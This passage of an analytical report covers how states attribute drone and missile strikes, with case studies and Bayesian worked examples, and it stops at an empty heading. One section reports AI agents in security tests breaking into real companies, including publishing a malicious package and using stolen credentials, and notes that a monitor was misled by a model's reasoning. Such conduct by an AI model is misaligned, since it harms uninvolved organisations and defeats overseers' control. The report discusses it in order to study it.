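To get the last column, A multiplies the two figures in each row, then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.545. B looks guiltier than before, but only because the wreckage has nearly ruled out attackers who had no reason to use B's model. The wreckage also counts slightly in favour of C's involvement, because an impostor is certain to use B's model, while a guilty B might have picked something harder to recognise. The odds of B against C therefore fall from 16 to 1 to a little under 10 to 1.

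B is still the much more likely culprit on these figures. But the result depends heavily on the 5 per cent, which should rise as more countries buy, copy and capture the same few designs. To tell whether B or C was responsible, A needs evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as the launch site or the operator's signals.

### The drone in Rize

On the night of 28 to 29 November 2026, a drone crashed and exploded on a tea plantation in Rize, a Turkish province on the Black Sea. It left a crater of about 70 square metres and broke windows in four houses but hurt nobody, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Foreign-made kamikaze drone crashes in Rize*. The provincial governor's office identified it as an FP-1, a one-way attack drone made by the Ukrainian company Fire Point, as Зеркало.az's *Украинский беспилотник FP-1 упал и взорвался в турецкой провинции Ризе* (2026) reported.

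The drone was quite likely of Ukrainian origin, but the identification is not final. Turkey's state news agency reported that an examination had found that the drone was of Ukrainian origin. *В Турции взорвался предположительно украинский ударный дрон* (2026), from the Ukrainian agency УНН, described the origin as unconfirmed, and Turkish specialists were still studying the wreckage. These reports did not establish who launched the drone or how it was navigating.

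A day later Ivan Us, a consultant at Ukraine's National Institute for Strategic Studies, suggested in 24 Канал's *Операція під чужим прапором* (2026) that Russia had launched a captured FP-1 at Turkey. He called this very probably a classic false flag, basing his argument on motive and timing. Ukraine had just hit Russian ships at Benghazi, in Libya, and some Western analysts had speculated that it used Turkish facilities to do so. Moscow, he argued, would have liked to spoil relations between Kyiv and Ankara. He added that Russia could have captured such drones.

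This is speculation. Us offered no physical evidence, and none had appeared by early December. He also works for an institute that advises Ukraine's president, and Ukraine has an interest in someone else being blamed. Even with a motive, Russia would have needed an intact Ukrainian drone, or enough parts to rebuild one, and a secret place to launch it. Many Ukrainian attack drones come down in Russia, but most of them explode or hit the ground at speed.

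A simpler explanation is that the drone strayed off course. Rize is only about 360 kilometres from Tuapse, a Russian oil port that Ukraine has attacked several times, and a long-range drone that lost its satellite signal near the Russian coast might well have flown on across the sea. The Rize drone was at least the third to crash in Turkey in this way, according to h.ua's *У Туреччині впав і вибухнув український ударний безпілотник FP-1* (2026). The earlier crashes make an accident more likely, though a careful catalyst would also prefer a country where stray drones were already familiar.

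If Russia did send the drone, a patch of tea bushes was an odd target. An explosion there was unlikely to turn Turkey against Ukraine, and a hit on a harbour or a barracks would have put far more pressure on Ankara. Defenders of the theory could reply that Russia wanted only an irritant, or that the drone missed. But replies like these could explain any target, so the choice of target does little to test the theory.

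### Tower 22

Soldiers can misidentify a drone even when nobody has disguised it. At dawn on 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, while most of the troops were asleep. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people.

The next day, two officials citing a preliminary report told reporters that the defenders may have mistaken the enemy drone for an American drone returning to the base at the same time and let it through, according to AP's *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan was mistaken* (2024). That explanation is easy to remember and still circulates.

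The Army's full inquiry reached a different conclusion. The Army withheld over half of the report's more than 4,500 pages, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a detailed account by The Washington Post. About a minute after the American drone finished its surveillance flight, an unknown object appeared on the base's radar, approaching from the south. The watch team and its main camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat or told people to take cover, and four minutes later it exploded in the living quarters.

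The inquiry blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Members of the watch team told investigators that they had seen no drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. Their radars could not distinguish drones from other objects, and the crew was exhausted after long night shifts. So the friendly drone was a distraction, and the final findings do not show that anyone mistook the attacker for it.

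About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a warning that local militias were using social media to discuss an attack. The militants may have timed the drone to arrive during the landing, when the base had a limited view of anything else. They would have needed to know the base's routine but not to imitate an American drone, although a look-alike would have given the crew another reason to ignore it.

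The attack was a proxy case, not a false flag. President Biden blamed Iran, which backs the militias, and Iran denied involvement. The Army's findings explain how the drone got past the crew, but they don't show whether anyone in Tehran approved the attack. The United States could be confident that an Iran-backed militia launched the drone and still not know how much Iran's leaders knew beforehand.

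## Malfunction, outside interference and intent

The militants who hit Tower 22 clearly meant to attack the base, but A cannot assume that anyone meant the drone to hit its frigate. Horowitz and colleagues group technical malfunction, human error and incomplete control over one's own forces under accidental escalation, but A has to separate these causes because each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What A would expect to find | What could look the same |
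|---|---|---|
| Ordered attack: B's leaders or commanders ordered the strike | Preparations beforehand, a valid command and a direct approach to the frigate | C giving the command through B's ground station |
| Unauthorised use: someone in B's forces attacked without permission | A valid command from one unit, then confusion and arrests in B | An ordered attack for which B punishes a scapegoat |
| Operator error: a crew launched by mistake or took the frigate for something else | An exercise, an inspection or a legitimate target nearby, and attempts to recall the drone | Unauthorised use, if the crew lies about what it meant to do |
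| Technical fault: a part or a program failed | Erratic flight, error messages and the same fault in other drones from the batch | Jamming, which can cause the same lost signal and drift |
| Unforeseen situation: the software worked as designed in conditions its designers had not considered | No error messages, and the same behaviour when engineers recreate the conditions | An ordered attack, or an outsider deceiving the sensors |
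| Interference: C jammed, spoofed or hijacked B's drone | Other receivers failing nearby, unexplained transmissions or malicious software on B's computers | A technical fault or, after a hijacking, an ordered attack |
| Imitation: C flew a copied, captured or bought drone | A launch site outside B's control and no drone missing from B's stocks | An ordered attack after which B falsifies its stock lists |

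Much of the evidence A is likely to find fits several of these explanations. B's denial that its government ordered an attack is consistent with all seven. A valid command to attack the ship could result from an ordered attack, unauthorised use, operator error or a hijacked ground station.

Investigators tend to look for something broken, so they can easily overlook errors caused by unforeseen situations. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites falsely indicated American missile launches. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle the designers had not allowed for, and that no part of the satellites had failed.

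The hit is also hard to explain by a navigation fault, unless the drone carried a sensor that could find ships. A drone flying blindly at deck height across a strait 30 kilometres wide has about a one in 250 chance of hitting a frigate 120 metres long, even if the ship is broadside on.

### What "intent" means for a machine

When people ask whether a drone "meant" to hit a ship, they may mean any of three things. The state's intent is what B's leaders wanted to happen. The operator's order is what a person told the system to do. The system's objective is the result its software was working towards when it acted, which engineers have to infer from its code and behaviour. In a pre-programmed drone, the objective is just the coordinates someone entered, but software that learns from examples may end up with an objective nobody gave it.

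*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes several ways an autonomous system could malfunction. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but not the situation it later meets. In the paper's example, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements starts following aid convoys. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a measure while defeating its purpose. A weapon tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire, for instance, might attack building sites and fireworks. Performance can also degrade because the world changes, such as when an army adopts new uniforms. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they suggest what investigators should look for but provide little evidence of how often such malfunctions happen.

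Only the state's intent and the operator's order bear on whether B committed a hostile act. The system's objective helps to explain what happened, but a machine cannot be guilty of anything. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, note that many scholars have concluded this because artificial systems lack moral agency. Even so, it is easy to describe machines as if they had motives. The same article says that the industrial robot that killed the Japanese worker Kenji Urada in 1981 mistook his maintenance work for an attempt to damage it. A factory arm of that period almost certainly could not interpret anything, and probably continued its programmed movement while he was in the way.

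Walker-Munro and Assaad imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy of refugees because accompanying drones have misread their sensor data and classified it as a military target. The pilot gave the order, but they argue that the two-way exchange between pilot and drones makes it difficult to say which member of the human-machine team made the decision. The important point for the refugees' government is that nobody on the other side wanted to kill refugees.

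A lack of hostile intent would not clear B of all responsibility. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treat the acts of a state's armed forces as the state's own, even when those forces exceed their orders. B might owe A an apology and compensation for using a badly tested weapon, but this would give A a much weaker reason to bomb B's naval base than a deliberate attack would.

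B's leaders could also want the strike without ordering it. They might send drones with loose targeting rules into a crowded strait, expecting that one would eventually hit something of A's. The logs would contain no order to attack the frigate, and the engineers could honestly report that the software had selected the target. A would have to look for intent in B's decision to deploy the drones with those rules.

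### A worked example

A can also use Bayes' rule, the method behind the earlier table on the drone's type, to interpret B's behaviour after the attack. In this example, A initially gives an ordered attack a probability of 50 per cent, malfunction 30 per cent, and interference and imitation 10 per cent each. All the figures are invented. For brevity, "malfunction" covers operator error, technical faults and unforeseen situations, and the example leaves out unauthorised use.

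A's examiners first establish that the drone is a type that B flies. B then invites A's investigators to inspect its launch orders, flight data and software. The likelihood columns give the chance of each event if the explanation in that row is true.

| Explanation | Starting belief | Likelihood of B's type | Belief after type | Likelihood that B opens records | Belief after records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
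| Ordered attack | 50% | 0.95 | 50% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Malfunction | 30% | 1.0 | 31% | 0.6 | 54% |
| Interference | 10% | 1.0 | 10% | 0.6 | 18% |
| Imitation | 10% | 0.8 | 8% | 0.6 | 14% |

The drone's type again barely changes the probabilities, even with allowances for two exceptions. The 0.95 allows for the chance that a guilty B used a foreign drone, and the 0.8 allows for the chance that a copy was poor enough for examiners to recognise.

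B's offer of records lowers the probability of an ordered attack to 14 per cent and raises that of a malfunction to 54 per cent, because B would be only a sixth as likely to make the offer if it were guilty.

These results reflect only B's willingness to open the records. Malfunction is still three times as likely as interference, because an innocent B would be equally willing to open them in either case. To tell the two apart, A needs the contents of the records, such as logs that engineers can replay.

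The figure of 0.1 is the weak point because it rests on the assumption that a guilty B has incriminating records and can't get rid of them. If B planned the strike carefully, it knew that A would ask for its records, and it could have given the order orally, kept a second set of files or planted traces of a foreign intrusion on its own computers. If such preparation raises a guilty B's chance of opening its records to 0.5, the offer lowers the probability of an ordered attack only from 50 to 45 per cent. At 0.6 the offer has no effect, because a guilty B is then as likely to open its records as an innocent one. This also hurts an innocent B, since A will discount its offer if A knows that a guilty B could have made the same one.

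B can do better by offering evidence that it could not have prepared. A might choose which files to see and demand them within hours, or compare B's files with data from a satellite company or a neutral country.

A state's refusal to open its military records is also evidence of an ordered attack, but its strength depends on how often innocent states refuse. With the table's figures, a refusal would raise the probability of an ordered attack to 69 per cent. If innocent states opened their records only 20 per cent of the time, the probability would rise to just 53 per cent.

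### India's BrahMos launch

A real case suggests that the lower figure is more realistic. On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and damaged property near Mian Channu, but hurt nobody. The BrahMos is a pre-programmed weapon. Its truck is called the "Mobile Autonomous Launcher", but "autonomous" here means that the truck can operate apart from the rest of its battery, and a human crew fires the missile.

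Pakistan had some reason to doubt that the missile from India was a deliberate attack. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* notes that a ceasefire in Kashmir had held for a year, only one missile had come, and it hit no military target. Pakistan's military called the missile "certainly unarmed" and did not accuse India of firing it intentionally, according to the Stimson Center.

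Even so, Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India and held back only because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss, according to unnamed sources cited in the South China Morning Post's *Pakistan had retaliatory strike plan after India’s accidental missile firing*. The report adds that India did not use the hotline between the two armies' commanders. Its air force was shutting down missile systems to prevent further launches, as a state that had launched by accident would do, but Pakistan heard nothing from India.

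India made its first statement two days after the launch. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The Pakistani Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022) lists the questions Pakistan asked in reply, several of which correspond to rival explanations. Pakistan asked what safeguards existed against accidental launches, how the missile came to turn towards Pakistan, why it had not destroyed itself and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling it. Pakistan also demanded a joint investigation, but India held an internal one.

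By August the explanation had changed. Janes (2022) reported that the Indian Air Force had dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from standard procedure. In *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that India was hiding systemic failures behind "individual human error" and that India would accept a joint investigation if it had nothing to hide.

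More details came out because one of the dismissed officers went to court. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force replied that a crew preparing to move in a road convoy had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box, and had failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching". This sounds like operator error rather than a technical malfunction, but the air force did not explain in its reply why the commander acted as he did, so some doubt remains about how deliberate the act was.

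NDTV reports that the officer, an engineer, says he followed procedure. His petition accused two colleagues of overriding safety messages and ignoring a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force denies that one of them was responsible for the unit's operations. The officer had reason to embarrass his former employer, yet he described ignored warnings rather than an order to fire at Pakistan. His account is therefore better evidence of an accident than India's official statements. But the Pakistani analyst Kazmi accuses the air force and Indian media of spreading selected information about the crew's conduct.

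The air force told the court that it had avoided a court martial partly because a trial would have made secret matters public, and because other countries wanted the technical details. So India refused to open its records even though it was probably innocent of an attack. Pakistan would have been wrong to treat that refusal as proof of guilt.

### The missile near a British aircraft

India's first explanation was wrong about the cause but right that nobody had ordered an attack. Russia's explanation of an incident later that year, which involved only crewed aircraft, was harder to judge. On 29 September 2022, two armed Russian Su-27 fighters shadowed an unarmed British RC-135 surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea for about 90 minutes, and one of them released a missile.

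Britain suspended its patrols, and the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote to his Russian counterpart. Russia replied on 10 October, blaming a technical malfunction and accepting that the incident had happened in international airspace, according to the government statement published by Parallel Parliament (2022). Britain then resumed the patrols with fighter escorts. Wallace told MPs that British analysis also pointed to a malfunction. But he added that Russian forces were "not beyond making the wrong calculation", as the BBC's *Russian jet released missile near RAF aircraft over Black Sea* reported.

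A year later, a BBC investigation, republished in full by RNZ as *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023), gave a different account. Three Western defence sources said a Russian ground controller had told the pilots something like "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission to fire. His missile launched but failed to lock on to the British aircraft. The other pilot swore at him, and he released a second missile, which fell from the wing. The RC-135 had intercepted the pilots' conversation.

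The sources are anonymous, and Britain has not released the intercepts. An American document leaked earlier called the incident "a near shoot-down", but Britain said that much of that leak was untrue or manipulated. A misread order is still probably the right explanation, because American officials had separately told the New York Times that the pilot misread one, though they thought the missile had not launched properly.

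If so, the pilot's intent differed from his government's. There is no sign that Moscow wanted to shoot down a British aircraft. The pilot fired on purpose because he took an ambiguous order from his controller as permission, which makes this a case of operator error even though he meant to hit the target. Some part of the missile may well have failed too, but that would explain why the crew survived, not why the pilot fired. "Technical malfunction" could therefore have been partly true and still misleading.

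What a victim says in public may differ from what its analysts believe. Wallace's agreement with Moscow that the cause was a malfunction looked like independent confirmation, since Britain had its own evidence. But the British government also wanted to avoid escalation and to conceal how much it could overhear, and the malfunction explanation gave both sides a way to back down.

The argument between the pilots was the best evidence that nobody had clearly ordered an attack. If the fighters had been autonomous drones, Britain would have had no such argument to overhear. A second drone running the same software might have made the same mistake.

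### AI models that broke into real companies

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to work out why its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, and a fourth case emerged in August. The models were software agents and controlled no weapons, but they chose their own actions for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, without a human command for each action.

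In the tests, a model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real security company's database.

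That company could have seen a package from a newly registered account with a disposable email address, followed by stolen credentials and an intruder in its database. This would have looked like an ordinary criminal attack ordered by someone. But the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. If one of them had traced the intrusion to Anthropic on its own, the explanation that this was a simulation with internet access left on by mistake would have sounded like a poor excuse.

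In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. Anthropic withdrew this judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it had relied too heavily on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

Several experiments led to the change. Investigators showed each result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so for only about 1 per cent during the run. The investigators also restarted the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of restarts,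 up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside the test's boundaries about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of cases. Telling the model explicitly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from using the original upload route.

Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards continuing its task and acted recklessly. Its methods for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak support, so it is still uncertain what the model "really believed". The finding about behaviour is stronger because it comes from changing the evidence and observing the model's response.

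The other cases looked similar from outside but had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the fictional target had the same name. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most of the later reruns.

None of these cases fits a single row of the table. Leaving the internet connected was an operator error, but the operators had ordered a simulated attack and the models pursued the objective against real targets. Misconfiguration also cannot explain all such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, after the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

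To classify the incidents, Anthropic needed the complete transcripts, working copies of the models and the ability to rerun them with altered evidence. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 runs and missed the fourth case, so it widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

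A would have none of this material after the attack on its frigate, though B might if it had kept the drone's software and sensor data. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. B would be much more reluctant to disclose as much about a secret weapon, and A might not be willing to wait eight weeks for an answer.

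## Tracing wreckage to a maker, a launch site and an operator

If B keeps its records closed, A has to start with the engine and the piece of wing that its divers recovered. A then needs a chain of separate inferences to link those parts to a decision by B's government.

| Question | Main evidence | How the answer can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Dimensions, materials, engine, warhead | Look-alike designs, or fragments too small or burnt to compare |
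| Who made it? | Construction details, serial numbers, production dates | Copies, or several factories building one design |
| Who owned it last? | Sales records, stock lists, matching weapons seized elsewhere | Resale, theft, capture or a secret transfer |
| Where did it take off? | Radar tracks, fuel capacity, direction of impact, flight computer, satellite images | Detours, low flight, launches from ships or aircraft |
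| Who launched it? | Control of the launch site, intercepted signals, witnesses | Infiltrators, false claims of responsibility |
| Who ordered the launch? | Intercepted orders, documents, defectors | Proxies acting alone, disobedient officers, forged orders |

Uncertainty builds up along the chain. If A were 90 per cent sure of each answer, assuming the earlier ones were right, it would be only about 53 per cent sure of all six (0.9⁶). But evidence about the last question can make up for gaps in the others. For example, a genuine recording of B's admiral ordering the strike would be more informative to A than any serial number.

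### Identifying the weapon

Examiners measure the pieces and compare them with weapons they have already handled. The first identification may be wrong. In 2026 Iran's Tasnim News showed a downed attack drone and called it Israeli. *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan*, by the munitions-identification consultancy ARES, instead names the Emirati state company EDGE Group as the maker, with "moderate-to-high confidence". A Sudanese armed group uses two other drones that ARES attributes to the same company, so Iran could identify the maker correctly and still not know who had flown this one.

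The way a drone is built is usually a better guide to its maker than its components are. In November 2022 Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, concluded that the Shaheds it had examined in Ukraine were Iranian, although they contained American-made components, according to FlightGlobal. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones* (2023) reported that CAR inspected two more drones the following July and concluded that Russia had probably begun building its own version. Defense Mirror's *Russia Localizes Production of Iranian Shahed Kamikaze Drones* reported that the Russian airframe lacked an internal structure found in the Iranian one and that the navigation system was different. Neither difference would have been visible in a photograph of the outside. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*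 describes Russia's repeated redesigns of the drone, which make reference samples go out of date.

The same kind of comparison could test Iran's unsupported claim that the United States framed it with LUCAS drones. The outline would not help much, because Army Recognition's *Iran Shahed-136 vs US LUCAS* (2026) describes the Shahed-136 and LUCAS as nearly identical in layout, with a delta wing, upright fins at the wingtips and a propeller at the back. An examiner would instead measure the wing and look for warhead parts and a satellite terminal, because the two drones differ in size, warhead and communications. The published figures describe intact drones and are not a tested way to identify burnt fragments.

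Communications equipment is the least reliable of these features. UNITED24 Media reports that leaked documents indicate Russia has fitted Shahed-type drones with SIM cards from European mobile carriers. A modem in the wreckage therefore does not rule out a Shahed, and the SIM card may come from a country other than the one operating the drone.

Chemists can also swab the fragments for explosive residue, identify the compounds and compare them with those in known warheads. Many countries make the common military explosives, so residue can sometimes rule out a particular warhead but seldom identifies a country by itself.

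### Serial numbers, dates and components

A serial number is most useful when examiners know which factory uses that series. Markings on debris in the United Arab Emirates suggested that in March 2026 Iran had used a drone from the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, Russia, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026). The drone also had a jam-resistant Russian navigation unit. Kyiv Post could not verify the reports of the find. If the reports are right, an investigator who assumed that the country that made the drone had also used it would have blamed Russia for an Iranian strike.

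Analysts can also use serial numbers to make a rough estimate of how many drones have been built. In October 2023 a fragment in Ukraine carried the number "Ы421", from which FDD's Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) inferred that Russia had probably built at least 400. This assumes that the factory numbered its drones consecutively from one, but a manufacturer can easily start at a higher number or skip some to mislead its enemies.

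Production dates are harder to dispute, because a drone can't be finished before its newest part is made. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), which uses CAR's field records, describes an Iranian Shahed recovered on 22 April 2023 that contained a voltage converter made by a Chinese company between 9 and 15 January that year. A similarly recent production date on a part in the frigate's wreckage would rule out C having bought or captured the complete drone years earlier, though C could still have fitted a new part to an old airframe.

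To trace a component, investigators photograph its markings, ask the manufacturer who bought that batch, then ask each buyer in turn the same question. CAR analysed a sample of nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-136-type drones documented between 2022 and 2024, and identified the brands of more than 1,400 from their markings alone. All but 15 of those components carried the brands of companies based in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran.

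Finding the buyers is harder. Hayes found no evidence that the manufacturers knew where their products would end up. The diversion usually happens further down the supply chain, often at a distributor, and tracing may get no further. Some chips are counterfeit, which CAR confirmed with the companies named on them. Even a genuine chip may have been made in a different country from the brand's. CAR also sees only part of what Ukraine recovers, and the condition of those items varies widely. Tracing works well for exposing the traders who supply a weapons programme, and CAR mainly uses it for that.

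Some suppliers and weapon makers remove markings from parts to prevent tracing. Daly reports that someone had deliberately damaged many of the markings on the Russian drone that hit Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026, and that Ukrainian examiners could identify several parts only through forensic reconstruction. Grinding removes a stamped number from a metal part, but stamping also compresses the metal underneath, and acid can make the number visible again. An examiner can sometimes open a chip's case and read the marks on the silicon.

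Erased markings are slight evidence against a frame-up. A manufacturer evading sanctions wants to hide its suppliers, but a catalyst, C, wants investigators to find parts that lead to the framed party, B. The inference fails if B's manufacturer routinely removes markings, because a careful C would then remove them too.

### Working back along the flight path

Holes and scorch marks show the direction from which a weapon arrived, but only for the last moments of its flight. Radar can extend the track further back, but the curve of the Earth limits its range. Even over flat ground, a radar mounted 20 metres up can detect a drone flying at 50 metres only within about 48 kilometres. If the drone flies at 190 km/h, the radar can track only the last quarter of an hour of a flight that may have lasted several hours.

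Microphones can pick up a drone flying too low for radar. If several stations record the engine, analysts can work out its position from differences in when the sound arrives. Each microphone has a range of only a few kilometres, so the method needs a dense network. Satellite photographs may show launch vehicles or burn marks on the ground if a satellite passed at the right time. Analysts can use intercepted signals to locate a control station, if the drone used one. The drone's own flight computer may contain the planned route.

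### The attack on Abqaiq and Khurais

Early on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities. The UN Panel of Experts (2020), which monitors the arms embargo on Yemen, counted at least 18 drone hits at the Abqaiq processing plant within nine minutes. At least four cruise missiles struck the Khurais oil field, and three more crashed in the desert. Saudi Arabia's daily oil output fell from 9.8 million barrels to about 4.1 million. The precision of the hits and a route point reportedly found in one drone's computer suggest that the flights were pre-programmed. The Panel does not describe any onboard software that selected targets.

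The Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed the attack within hours and said they had used ten drones, but the damage didn't match that claim. In *Security Council Briefing on the eighth report of the Secretary General*, DiCarlo summarised what UN staff had seen and said the impact points indicated more weapons, of different types. The Houthis also described a new drone that could drop four bombs. They promised to show it soon but had not done so by the time the Panel reported.

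The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, blamed Iran on the day of the attack. Saudi Arabia was more careful. *Saudi military presents evidence of Iranian involvement in oil facility attacks* (Binnie) reports that its military spokesman, Turki al-Maliki, displayed debris on 18 September and called the weapons Iranian-made. He said the attack came from the north and was "unquestionably sponsored by Iran", but he did not directly accuse Iran of launching it (Al Arabiya, 2019). He was still looking for the exact launch point, and Rappler noted that he would not say whether Iran was responsible. Iran denied any involvement.

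### How far the drones could have flown

The Panel tested the Houthi claim with a simple formula. If a drone carries *F* litres of fuel, burns *b* litres an hour and flies at *v* kilometres an hour, its maximum range is

*R* = (*F* ÷ *b*) × *v*.

The drone's main tank held 25 litres. The engine appeared to be an unlicensed copy of a British one that burns about 8.2 litres an hour at cruising power, so a full tank would last roughly three hours. At an estimated 180 to 210 km/h, the drone could fly 540 to 630 kilometres. The Panel measured about 1,200 kilometres from Abqaiq to the nearest Houthi-held territory.

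The calculation assumes still air, and the result depends heavily on the amount of fuel and how quickly the engine burns it. One UN member state told the Panel about a second, 10-litre tank, which the Panel did not find in the debris. A member state also suggested a total of 60 litres, but the Panel did not believe this much would fit. The Washington Institute (2020) assumed an Iranian engine that burns much more fuel.

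| Assumption | Fuel | Fuel burned per hour | Maximum range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tank only | 25 litres | 8.2 litres | 540–630 km |
| With the reported second tank | 35 litres | 8.2 litres | 760–900 km |
| The total that the Panel rejected | 60 litres | 8.2 litres | about 1,320–1,540 km |
| Washington Institute's engine | 25–35 litres | 25.2 litres | 180–300 km |

Only the rejected figure would have put Abqaiq within reach of Yemen, so the Panel's inspection of the fuselage mattered more than the calculations. The Washington Institute's range is only a rough estimate. It assumes the engine burns 420 grams of fuel a minute, which appears to be the rate at full power and would make the range too low. But it also treats a kilogram of petrol as a litre, which makes the range too high.

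The Panel calculated that the cruise missiles held about 212 litres of fuel and burned 3.12 litres a minute, enough for 68 minutes of flight, or around 800 kilometres at 735 km/h. Khurais was about 1,000 kilometres from Houthi territory. The United States gave the UN similar range limits of 700 kilometres for the missiles and 900 kilometres for the drones, according to the United Nations (2019).

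The Panel said the distances were well beyond even the most optimistic estimate of the drone's range, which slightly overstated the case based on range alone. The Washington Institute estimated that the distances were closer to 1,000 kilometres for Abqaiq and 900 for Khurais. If the drone had a second fuel tank, which is unconfirmed, and flew at the top estimated speed, it could cover 1,000 kilometres with a steady tailwind of about 24 km/h.

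But such a drone would have arrived from the south. The Panel examined the holes in the tanks and towers and found that the weapons had reached Abqaiq from the north or north-west and Khurais from the north or north-east. A surveillance camera at Khurais recorded one missile coming in at a shallow angle from that side. The United States told UN staff that data from one drone's debris placed it at a point about 200 kilometres north-west of Abqaiq during its flight. The Panel could not verify this independently.

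The direction of impact is much weaker evidence when the launch site is close. Suppose a drone approaches from the south, turns aside 50 kilometres short of the plant, flies a half-circle around it and attacks from the north. The detour adds about 157 kilometres (π × 50). A drone with a range of 900 kilometres could do this from anywhere within about 740 kilometres. A flight from Yemen was already at or beyond the limit of the drone's range, so the extra distance makes the Houthi account very hard to believe.

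A weapon's range only rules out launch sites that are too far away. A weapon with a range of 900 kilometres could have reached Abqaiq from southern Iraq, Kuwait, much of western Iran or most of the Gulf. One with a range of 300 kilometres could barely have reached it from the Iranian mainland, so the Washington Institute considered three other possible launch points: Iran's Farsi Island, 230 kilometres away, a site inside Saudi Arabia, and a modified semi-submersible vessel.

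The method is almost useless when a drone is launched from a ship, because the ship can carry it to any stretch of sea inside the circle and leave before anyone looks for it. An aircraft can do the same. Ukrainian officials say Russia has used Shahed-type drones to carry two small attack drones and release them in flight, according to UNITED24 Media. Anyone who calculated the launch area from a small drone's battery would then miss the carrier drone's launch site by hundreds of kilometres.

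### Who made the weapons

UN investigators took nine months to reach a conclusion about who had made the weapons. In December 2019 the UN Secretariat, which was examining whether Iran had broken restrictions on arms transfers, said it could not yet corroborate that the weapons were Iranian. DiCarlo added that some missile components might be copies of the named manufacturers' products.

The Panel's early tracing shows why this was difficult, since none of the components it traced had led to Iran at that stage. Ignition coils from a matching batch had gone to a company in India, fuel regulators to one in Britain, and flow monitors through Hong Kong to Shenzhen. Two of the missile engines were copies of a Czech design but contained some original Czech parts, which came from engines sold to a Hong Kong company in 2010 and 2011. Someone had tried to erase the markings on a small Swiss motor,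 but the Panel could still read a number.

By June 2020 the Secretariat had better evidence. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) assessed both the drones and the missiles, or parts of them, as "of Iranian origin". A manufacturer had confirmed sending two of the missiles' fuel-pressure sensors to its distributor in Iran in March 2018. An ignition coil from a drone of the same type, which was used in an attack in May 2019, had gone to Iran in 2016. The missile engines resembled one that Iran had exhibited in 2016. The missile debris also matched sections that the US Navy had seized from a boat in the Arabian Sea, including their reference numbers and project labels. The seized navigation parts carried stickers in Farsi.

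The combined evidence is much stronger than any single item. Iran could plausibly say that somebody had resold a pressure sensor, and it told the UN that its government did not have to monitor the sensor. Resale would not explain the matching engine design, labels and construction. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said Washington had "coerced the Secretariat" into using forged documents, according to Crisis Group.

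The debris had a weak chain of custody. Saudi officials had moved it to Riyadh before the Panel visited the plants on 20 and 21 September. Because of how they stored it, the Panel could not always tell whether an engine came from the May or the September attack. The matching missile came from the US Navy, which was not neutral either. But some evidence was still in place, and planting all of it would have been far harder than supplying a few loose parts. Small metal cubes embedded in the pipes at Khurais matched those in the seized warhead, and the Panel saw the crater where one missile had crashed.

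### Who launched them

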